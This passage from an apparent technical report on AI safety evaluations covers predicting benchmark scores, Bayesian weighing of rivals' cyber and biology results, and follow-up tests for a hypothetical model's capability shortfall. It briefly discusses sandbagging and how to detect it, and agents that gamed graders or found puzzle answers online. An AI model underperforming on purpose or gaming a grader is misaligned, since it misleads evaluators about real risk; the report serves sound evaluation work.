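Working in logits also avoids impossible predictions. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a straight line in percentage points to predict 34 models' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond from their scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. For a model that scores 75% on the coding test, the line predicts 85% on the science test, with a 95% range of 69% to 101%.

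Next, BenchPress rescales the scores on each benchmark so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A model's score then shows how far it is above or below the average on that test, whether the test is easy or hard.

The third step is the prediction itself. BenchPress gives every model two numbers, *u₁* and *u₂*, and every benchmark two numbers, *v₁* and *v₂*. With the averages already set to zero, its formula comes down to:

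predicted score = the model's average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

"Rank-2" means that two numbers per model and two per benchmark have to account for all the ways particular models are better or worse at particular tests. The program starts with random values, finds the best-fitting numbers for the models while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. A small penalty discourages extreme values. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried other ranks and found that rank 2 gave the lowest error on hidden scores.

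Finally, BenchPress undoes the rescaling and the logit. Suppose a model averages 0.5 standard deviations above the rest and its correction for a cyber test is −0.2. Its predicted score is then 0.3 standard deviations above that test's average. If the test has an average of 0 logits and a standard deviation of 1 logit, the prediction is 0.3 logits, or 57%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding some of each model's known scores and having it predict them. Its median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.43.

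A developer with a new model faces a harder problem, because the table contains nothing about that model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this case on 27 models, predicting each one's scores from data on models released earlier and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one of the model's own scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The last figure overstates the accuracy of the predictions because the study counts the scores it reveals as predictions with zero error. The table has 21 scores for Grok 3 Beta, so revealing ten of them makes nearly half the "errors" zero by definition, and the median is the smallest of the 11 real ones. The figure of 4.83 is also somewhat too favorable for the same reason, though less so.

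### When to trust a prediction

A median error of under 5 points means half the errors are larger, and some are much larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time. With their best method, these ranges were 27 points wide, or about 13 points either side of the prediction. If BenchPress predicts 50% for a model, a true score of 38% would not be unusual.

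Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions of a model's scores got worse when they removed every other model whose scores correlated with its own at 0.95 or higher. Removing all other models from the same developer made no clear difference. A model from another company with a similar pattern of strengths is therefore probably a better comparator than an older model from the same company with a different pattern. They say BenchPress can't predict reliably if no model in the table has a similar pattern.

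Predictions also improved when:

- the table had more of the model's own scores
- more models had taken the target benchmark
- another benchmark closely tracked it
- the table included models released not long before the one in question

Dangerous-capability tests tend to do badly on the second of these because few outsiders run them and developers often keep the tasks private. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many models' results on the target benchmark they gave BenchPress. The typical 80% range was 32 points wide with results from five models and 23 points wide with results from 20. Heron's developer may well have results from closer to five.

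A chatbot can also make such predictions. Given scores for five similar models with all names hidden, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.70 points, about the same as BenchPress. With the names visible, its median error fell to 3.50 points, perhaps because it had memorized some of the published results. An auditor who asks a chatbot for an expected score should hide the names, because otherwise it may partly recall the score instead of predicting it.

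### Calculating a shortfall

A developer with one test and a few comparators doesn't need to complete a whole table. It can draw a line through the comparators' results. In this made-up example, three comparators have taken a cyber test, and the general score is an average of benchmarks that have nothing to do with cyberattack:

| Model | General score | Cyber score | Cyber score in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
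| Comparator A | 40 | 27% | −1 |
| Comparator B | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Comparator C | 60 | 73% | +1 |
| Model under test, predicted | 55 | 62% | +0.5 |
| Model under test, actual | 55 | 40% | −0.4 |

The predicted score rises by 1 logit for every 10 points of general score and is 0 logits, or 50%, at a general score of 50. A model with a general score of 55 should therefore score +0.5 logits, or 62%. It scored 40%, or −0.4 logits, which is 0.9 logits below the prediction.

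Whether that shortfall is large depends on how far models usually fall from the line. The three comparators lie exactly on it, unlike real data, so the developer has to estimate the usual scatter from a larger set of models or from similar tests. If the standard deviation is 0.4 logits, the shortfall is 2.3 standard deviations. If the scatter is also normally distributed, only about one model in 80 would fall that far below the line by chance.

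That overstates the case, because three models can't fix the line precisely. The standard formula for predicting a new point from a fitted line is:

uncertainty = scatter × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here *n* is the number of comparators, *x* is the general score of the model under test, and *x̄* is the comparators' average general score. With these numbers the square root is √(1 + 0.33 + 0.125), or 1.2, which raises the uncertainty from 0.4 to 0.48 logits. The shortfall is now 1.9 standard deviations, and the range within two standard deviations of the prediction is 39% to 81%, which just includes the actual score of 40%. With 20 comparators spread over a similar range, this correction would almost vanish.

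Some of the scatter is luck. If the tasks are independent, a score of 40% on a 50-task test has a standard error of about 7 points, or 0.3 logits. The same shortfall on a longer test would be harder to attribute to luck.

The comparison for Heron is cruder because its developer has only one comparator, Kestrel. Kestrel's 64% is +0.58 logits and Heron's 30% is −0.85, a gap of 1.4. Either model can be off the line, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4 × √2, or 0.57, and the gap is 2.5 standard deviations. But Heron's developer only noticed Kestrel because it did so well. Models that get attention for a high cyber score are likely to be above the line, so comparing Heron with one of them is likely to exaggerate its shortfall. The developer can correct for this by choosing comparators by their general scores before looking up their cyber scores, and keeping those with disappointing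 results.

Checking many tests creates a similar problem. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an ordinary model, there is more than a one in three chance that at least one will show a shortfall of at least two standard deviations.

For the general score, a developer could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives a model's expected score on that benchmark at any point on the index. The curve becomes a straight line if the benchmark score is in logits. According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used the same approach to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, with both internal and public benchmarks.

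A highly specialised model can have a low index value and still be very capable in its own field. A model built for hacking would therefore score far above the line on hacking tests. Including it as a comparator would raise the predictions for other models and produce meaningless shortfalls.

### Do these datasets include dangerous abilities?

These prediction methods have hardly been tested on dangerous capabilities. Ruan and colleagues used general tests such as school and university exam questions, grade-school arithmetic and short programming exercises. The clearest dangerous-capability test among BenchPress's 133 benchmarks is CyberGym, whose 1,507 tasks involve reproducing known software vulnerabilities. None of the categories in the table is for biological or chemical weapons. The median error of 4.6 points therefore applies mostly to mathematics, coding, agent tasks and general knowledge,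 and it may not carry over to a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

CyberGym also doesn't seem to measure only general strength. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed their completed table, the first factor ranked models by overall ability, and the second separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. CyberGym was at the far end of the second factor, on the side of mathematics and web research. A prediction based only on a model's average score would miss this second factor.

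Epoch AI's separate cyber index covers cyber better than its general index does, and draws partly on tests that aren't in the general one. Epoch AI puts its subject indexes on the same scale as the general index, so a model with 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with 160 overall. A model with 155 overall and 145 in cyber has a 10-point shortfall in cyber. To get a subject index, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the subject's benchmarks. This requirement could exclude some of the models with the strongest inability claims, because they score close to zero.

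### Why the strongest model is hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that high-scoring models were easier to predict than low-scoring ones, but most of the high-scoring models had peers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out within a few months of each other and all scored near the top of the table. The finding may not hold for a model that is well ahead of every other, because its developer has to extrapolate beyond the highest-scoring comparator.

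For a model with a general score of 75, the line through the three comparators predicts +2.5 logits, or 92%. The formula above gives an uncertainty of 0.84 logits, compared with 0.48 for the model at 55, so the range within two standard deviations of the prediction runs from 69% to 98%. Even this range assumes that the line stays straight where there is no data.

Recent forecasts have often been too low. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. AISI measures cyber ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections again, according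 to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These forecasts used release dates instead of other benchmark scores, but both methods share the weakness of assuming that a trend will continue past the last data point.

Ruan and colleagues designed their method for this kind of extrapolation, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that it is the better tool when all the available comparators are weaker. Sometimes no extrapolation is necessary. If several weaker models all score 70% on a test and the strongest model scores 40%, the low score needs explaining, whatever the exact shape of the fitted line.

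### What differences between developers imply

After the general component, Burnham found a second one that was only borderline significant. Models with high values on it did relatively well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague said of it, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

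*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* shows a similar divide. Compared with what their coding scores predicted, Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on the science test and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. But the next Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 2.9 points higher than predicted, so subtracting 7 points to correct for the developer would have made the prediction about 10 points too low. General scores from several fields are safer to use because they show directly which fields a model is stronger in. BenchPress can use every score a model has, which may be why removing a developer's other models made its predictions only slightly worse.

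Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the training each one needs. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

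In the deep world, a model that is good at everything else should also be good at cyberattack, so a shortfall there probably means the testers missed something. In the contingent world, the developer may never have trained the model on such tasks, so the low score may be accurate. The truth is likely in between and may differ by subject. Customers pay for coding ability, and finding and exploiting bugs takes much the same skills, so cyber scores should follow general scores fairly closely. Hardly anyone pays for help with pathogens, and a developer may deliberately leave such material out of the training data. A shortfall in biology is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden ability than an equal shortfall in cyber.

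### Factors are not necessarily abilities

Finding that one factor explains most of the variance in scores does not show that models have a general intelligence, or how much of it Heron has. That depends on construct validity, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies, including those of Ruan and colleagues and of Ilić and Gignac, is largely a stand-in for model size.

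Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could explain. Size predicted scores moderately well on some tasks and poorly on others, explaining 52% of the variance on one about humorous names but only 12% on a logic puzzle about liars. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences a set of abilities, none of them dominant, and those abilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. It fitted the data better than a pure factor model and predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an observational scaling law did.

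A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so size does not fully explain why the scores correlate. A factor can also be useful for prediction without being a real ability. But when a sample includes both tiny and huge models, size alone makes the scores correlate, and the fit looks better than it would among models of one size. Heron's developer should therefore use models near Heron's level to estimate how far scores usually fall from the prediction.

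Small samples can also make two tests look more closely related than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between a test of professional work and a test of web searching, but only five models had taken both, all of them leading models. They warn against reading anything into the result. The same caution applies to a cyber test that appears to track general ability perfectly across five models.

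### What a shortfall does and does not establish

A shortfall means that a model's score is unusually low given its general scores and the chosen comparison models. Weak elicitation, sandbagging and a real lack of training can all produce the same shortfall, so it doesn't establish that the model has a latent capability.

The error may also be in the general score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, so benchmark scores can overstate what a model can do. If such training had raised the example model's general score from 50 to 55, the correct prediction would be 50% and the shortfall would be an unremarkable 0.4 logits.

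The error goes the other way when the comparators' general benchmark scores are inflated. Their cyber scores are then low relative to their general scores, so the line predicts too low a cyber score for a model whose general scores are not inflated. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers, so using only open-weight comparators could hide a shortfall in the deployed model's cyber score.

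The size of a shortfall also doesn't show how much it matters to the safety case. Suppose comparators predict 20% and a model scores 8%. This shortfall of 1.1 logits is larger than the one in the example, but if the threshold is 50%, both scores are far below it. In the example, the predicted 62% is above that threshold and the actual 40% is below it, so the inability claim depends on which is closer to the truth.

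A score that doesn't fall short of the prediction is poor evidence that the model can't do better. If every tester had used the same low token limit, it would have affected every model's score, and a model could have matched its predicted score exactly and still been able to solve much longer tasks with a larger token budget.

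## How far a rival's result should raise doubt about the claim

Heron's shortfall is suspicious, but before acting on it the developer needs to know how likely the inability claim is to be false. That depends on how likely that was before Kestrel came out, and on how much more often a rival like Kestrel succeeds when a model like Heron has a latent capability than when it doesn't. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two.

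### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To turn odds of *a* to *b* back into a probability, divide *a* by *a* + *b*, so odds of 3 to 9 are 3/12, or 25%. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. The claim is false if Heron could reach the threshold of 25 tasks when elicited as fully as the risk model requires, and the evidence is that a rival reached it:

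likelihood ratio = (chance the rival passes if Heron has the latent capability) / (chance the rival passes if Heron lacks it)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the developer thought there was a 10% chance that the claim was false. A rival like Kestrel would have a 60% chance of passing if Heron has the capability and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A pass would therefore triple the odds that the claim is false, from 1:9 to 3:9, raising the doubt from 10% to 25%.

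Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 developers in this position, 100 have made a false claim, and 60 of those see a rival pass. The other 900 have made a true claim, and 180 of those see a rival pass. So the claim is false for 60 of the 240 developers who see a rival pass, or one in four.

The starting figure matters as much as the ratio. A developer that had elicited its model thoroughly might start at 1% doubt, and the same result would raise that only to 3%. A developer that had just pasted in the tasks and graded the first replies might start at 30% and end at 56%. The starting figure already reflects Heron's score of 15, so the developer can't cite that score again as a reason to dismiss Kestrel.

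A reported pass is also weaker evidence than a real one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that companies' public statements about their models may be incomplete, rest on tests that aren't comparable, or exaggerate performance. If a rival without the ability had a one in five chance of reporting a pass, the two chances would be 0.68 and 0.36, and the doubt would rise to 17% instead of 25%.

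### When two rivals count as one

Merlin, the other rival, passes too. If its result is independent of Kestrel's, the developer multiplies the odds by 3 again. They become 9 to 9, which puts the doubt at 50%.

Here, the two rivals' results are independent if learning that Kestrel passed would not help someone predict whether Merlin passed, once they knew whether Heron had the capability. Results that are independent in this sense will still be related overall, because both are related to what Heron can do.

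Distillation violates this condition. If Merlin's developer trained it on Kestrel's outputs, Merlin will probably pass once Kestrel has, whether or not Heron has the capability. Suppose Merlin's chance of passing is now 0.9 if Heron has the capability and 0.75 if it lacks it. The ratio is 1.2, so the odds go from 3:9 to 3.6:9, and the doubt rises only from 25% to about 29%.

The error grows with the number of rivals. Five independent passes with a ratio of 3 each would raise the doubt from 10% to 96%. If four of the five models were distilled from the fifth, and their passes had a ratio of 1.2 each, the doubt would rise to 41%.

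Checking who trained on whose outputs is not enough, because rivals can be dependent without any distillation. For example, two companies may have bought similar sets of exploitation exercises. The 50% figure is therefore close to an upper limit for two rivals of this kind.

### Why a rival's failure reassures so little

If Kestrel had failed, the relevant chances would be 0.4 and 0.8, a ratio of 0.5, and the doubt would fall from 10% to about 5%. That is a much smaller change than the rise to 25%, and it would be smaller still if a rival with the ability sometimes failed to show it when tested.

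Suppose instead that 0.6 and 0.2 are the chances that the rival *has* the ability, and that a test reveals it only half the time. The chances of a pass drop to 0.3 and 0.1, so their ratio is still 3. The chances of a failure rise to 0.7 and 0.9, a ratio of 0.78, so a failure now lowers the doubt only to 8%. A test that often misses the ability therefore makes a pass less likely but no less informative, and makes a failure very weak evidence.

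Real tests miss abilities for several reasons. OpenAI had tried further training, agent software and different prompts, but its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) still describes the results as a lower bound because more work on any of these could reveal more ability. A test with only a few attempts can also miss an ability through bad luck.

A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview failed in April 2026 to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network representing industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure didn't necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

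The weight given to failures can decide the whole assessment. Suppose Heron has five comparable rivals, and one passes while four fail. If the tests are perfect and the rivals independent, the doubt falls from 10% to 2%. If the tests detect an ability only half the time, the doubt rises to 11%. A developer that cites the four failures needs evidence that the rivals' testers tried hard.

### Smaller and larger rivals

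A rival model's success should raise more doubt about the claim if the rival is weaker than the deployed model, because a stronger rival may have succeeded through its greater general ability. The table illustrates the difference with example numbers, starting each case from a 10% chance that the claim is wrong.

| Result | Chance if Heron has the capability | Chance if Heron lacks it | Ratio | New doubt |
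|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rival passes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| Similar rival fails, perfect test | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Similar rival fails, weak test | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 8% |
| Much weaker rival passes | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |
| Much stronger rival passes | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Much stronger rival fails, perfect test | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 3% |

Only the last row describes a case where a rival's failure is really reassuring. If a well-tested model far ahead of Heron can't do something, Heron probably can't either.

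The weaker rival must be weaker in general ability. A small model built for hacking might pass with probability 0.3 if Heron has the capability and 0.25 if Heron lacks it, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 1.2.

A low price isn't a reliable sign of a weak model either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, on tasks that both solved every time. The two models performed about equally on AISI's set of short cyber tasks. Someone who assumed from its price that DeepSeek's model was far weaker would overstate what its successes imply about a deployed model's capabilities.

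### The biology warnings of 2025

Within weeks of one another in 2025, several developers stopped ruling out that their models had dangerous biological abilities. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections that its policy requires once a model might give real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with that rating. At the start of August Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN weapons.

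This looks like strong evidence that leading models gain such abilities together, but the companies had not confirmed that their models had them. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent crossed its threshold, and it gave the same explanation when it treated gpt-5-thinking as High. A company may announce that it can't rule out an ability when its model has the ability or has merely come close. If the chance of such an announcement is 0.8 when the claim is false and 0.5 when it is true, the ratio is 1.6, and a 10% doubt about the claim rises to 15%.

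The dates also reflect how cautious each company was. Anthropic later attributed its decision to improving test results, as one would expect if the ability itself was growing. But ChatGPT agent did about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as the earlier o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. A company may also become more careful because a competitor has. The two announcements would then be no more independent than results from Kestrel and a model distilled from it.

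Some similar models got no such warning. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous model, did not require ASL-3. Anthropic also did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, which it trained on the same kinds of data as Opus 4 and described in the same system card. Models from one developer, trained in similar ways, can therefore fall on different sides of a biology threshold, at least in the developer's judgement.

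Silence from other companies is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not among them. A company that hasn't published a warning level has none to report reaching, so an auditor shouldn't treat its silence as if its model had failed a capability test.

### The UK's simulated networks

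The cyber record is better, because one institute ran the tests and models passed or failed them outright. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Each model in the table could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Developer | Released | Attempts completed | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
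|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Anthropic | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Anthropic | – | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI at first reported that GPT-5.5 solved the network in 2 of 10 attempts. Models from two companies solved it within weeks of each other, and a third company's model did so about three months later. NIST reported that by the time of the Kimi K3 test, four publicly released closed models had solved it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

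Kimi K3's single success is a small real example of the problem facing Heron's developer. It averaged 17 steps and finished once, while Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 and failed to finish in ten attempts. Anyone who had claimed from those failures that Opus 4.6 couldn't complete such an attack should have become much less confident in July, because a model that got about as far on average had done so. Even with a true success rate of 10%, Opus 4.6 would have had a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

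The split was much sharper on Zero Energy, the harder network that both Astra models solved in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. AISI spent five months building it, with the security company SpecterOps, and planted no weak route for models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Between the two models the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost from $429 to $168. (A setup error gave the Astra models more starting access than AISI had intended.)

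All three models came from OpenAI, so Zero Energy doesn't yet provide evidence about how closely rivals' models resemble one another. AISI expects to test other companies' models later. But the gap between Sol and Astra shows that one company's consecutive models can go from failing every attempt to succeeding at every attempt, so we can't assume a model has an ability because a close relative does.

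The underlying difference was less abrupt, because GPT-5.6 Sol could do some of what GPT-6 Astra did, only less often. The security company Irregular tested both models on tasks of varying difficulty, many of them against real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges of its main test, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category.

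In a long attack, such differences can decide whether a model finishes. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it finishes 52%. These figures assume that every step is equally hard and that a model can't retry, which isn't true of the real networks. Heron's developer should therefore compare how far each model got as well as whether it finished. A rival completing an attack is more worrying if Heron stalls at step 28 than if it stalls at step 5.

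Even partial progress needs careful interpretation because, as AISI points out, a run may stall either because the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track during a long task. This matters for an inability claim because better agent software, or a human attacker who takes over at the difficult point, could make up for losing track more easily than for a lack of skill.

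### How large should the ratio be?

The ratio of 3 in the running case depends on how often a cause that gives one model an ability also gives it to the other. Suppose that with chance *r* Kestrel and Heron share the decisive cause, so that both have the ability or neither does. Otherwise Kestrel passes one time in three, whatever Heron can do. Then:

chance of a pass if Heron has the capability = r + (1 − r)/3

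chance of a pass if Heron lacks it = (1 − r)/3

Setting *r* to 0.4 gives the 0.6 and 0.2 used above. If *r* is 0.1, the chances are 0.4 and 0.3, and a 10% doubt rises to only 13%. If *r* is 0.7, the chances are 0.8 and 0.1, and the same doubt rises to 47%. People who disagree about how worried Heron's developer should be largely disagree about *r*.

One reason for a low value is that Kestrel's success may come from specialised training. Its developer may have paid for thousands of exploitation exercises that were not part of Heron's training, in which case Kestrel's success has no bearing on what is latent in Heron. Uneven results among real models are consistent with this. NIST found that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable US models achieved it in an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones from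 start to finish once. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits, though the two government institutes that ran the tests offered no explanation.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's results are uneven too. It matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, but on The Last Ones, a long attack, it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the leading models for cyber even at release. A developer that treated V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 as equally capable because of their short-task results would have predicted performance on the long attack poorly.

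However, leading developers train on much of the same public text and code, use similar methods, and sell to customers who want the same things. Their results also agree more often than a list of exceptions suggests. AISI tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a data analyst might solve to those that need a seasoned expert. At all four levels, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. Such a close match would be surprising if cyber ability depended mostly on each company's private choices.

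When companies cross a threshold at about the same time, this supports a high *r* less than it seems to. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from different companies, both completed The Last Ones in spring 2026. But Heron's developer needs to know how often a model that tests *below* a level its peers have reached turns out to have had the ability all along. Both of these models passed, so neither is an example of such a case.

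For cyber, a ratio of around 3 seems defensible when the two models are closely matched in general ability and the same tester ran both under the same conditions. The ratio should be lower for biology, where the 2025 warnings were precautionary and scores probably follow general ability less closely. A ratio of 8 would need evidence that the two models are closely connected, for example that Kestrel learned the skill from Heron's answers.

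Better data could replace these judgements. The most useful dataset would cover models that at first scored below a threshold. For each model, it would record whether a rival of similar general ability passed and whether a later, much more thorough attempt elicited the capability. Suppose there were 40 such models and 10 turned out to have the capability. If the rival had passed in 7 of those 10 cases and in 6 of the other 30, a rival's pass would be 3.5 times as likely when the model had the capability as when it didn't (0.7 / 0.2). With so few cases, this ratio would still be rough, since 5 out of 10 instead of 7 would give 2.5.

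AISI is well placed to collect this for cyber, because it tests several companies' models and has run some of them with safeguards off. It could retest models that failed The Last Ones, using current agent software and larger token budgets. If most of them still failed while similar rivals passed, developers could justify a small update. If many passed, a rival's pass would justify a ratio well above 3. Biology would need its own dataset, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

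## Finding out why the model scored lower than its rivals

Kestrel's success raised to 25% the chance that the claim about Heron's inability is wrong, but it doesn't explain why Heron solved only 15 of the 50 tasks. The developer can find out by testing Heron again, because each possible cause would produce different results.

| Cause of the shortfall | What the developer should see | Can the inability claim survive? |
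|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Heron's score rises with better prompts, tools or agent software | Only if the improved score stays below the threshold |
| Refusals counted as failures | The transcripts contain refusals, and a version trained not to refuse scores higher | Only if the improved score stays below the threshold |
| Smaller test budget | Runs stop at the limit while still making progress | Only if the improved score stays below the threshold |
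| Sandbagging | Heron does well on harmless tasks that need similar skills, and a little fine-tuning raises its score sharply | Only if the improved score stays below the threshold |
| Dangerous material filtered out of Heron's training data | Better software and bigger budgets barely help, fine-tuning helps slowly, and putting the missing information in the prompt helps a lot | Yes, unless attackers can supply the information |
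| Special training of the rival | Other models of Heron's general ability score about the same as Heron, and Kestrel is the exception | Yes, unless attackers can cheaply give Heron the same training |

Several causes can contribute to the gap at once, and the developer doesn't have to account for all 17 tasks that separate the two models. Heron needs ten more solutions to reach the threshold of 25. If refusals explain three of the missing tasks, the token limit explains four and Kestrel's special training explains the other ten, then Heron can solve 22. The claim still holds, but its margin shrinks from ten tasks to three.

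Kestrel's score of 32 may also be too high. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found agents that had obtained solutions or gamed the grader. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar cases, including agents that found the answers to capture-the-flag puzzles in online blogs. If Kestrel passed ten tasks in these ways, most of the gap would be an error in its score.

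### The follow-up tests, cheapest first

Reading the transcripts of the original test takes little extra work, because the runs already exist. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy detector in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, declaring them unsolvable. Two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although AISI had instructed them to use one every turn. A pass rate counts all of this as failure, even though none of it shows a lack of hacking skill.

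Transcripts also expose faults in the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. In their own study of an airline customer-service test, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated by nearly 50% how often agents could succeed five times in a row. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep checking until they find no more spurious failures, and to let an independent reviewer read the individual runs.

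Heron's developer can sort the 35 failures into refusals, broken tools, exhausted budgets, attempts abandoned early and full attempts that went wrong. If ten or more failed for reasons other than a lack of skill, the claim is doubtful. Heron more likely lacks the skill if nearly all were sustained attempts that took a wrong approach.

The next test is to raise the budget, which was 2 million tokens per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of Heron's 50 tasks would cost around $2,500. The attacker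 in Heron's risk model, who has $1,000 to spend, could afford about 100 attempts.

A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. That length rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget goes from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. So if Heron solves the short tasks and misses the long ones, the budget is one of the most likely causes. On simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no particular technical skill needed from the operator.

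The original logs can suggest whether a bigger run is worthwhile. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure how fast a score is still rising when the budget runs out:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. Suppose Heron had found 14 of its 15 solutions within the first million tokens. Its score was then 28% at half budget and 30% at full budget, which makes the slope 6.6 points. If that rate continued, Heron would solve about 20 tasks at 50 million tokens. But this forecast depends on a single task, so the developer should pay for the larger run. (Imposing a lower budget on completed runs in this way also keeps the model and the test the same, which *Beyond Success Rate* (2026)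 recommends for any claim about the effect of budgets.)

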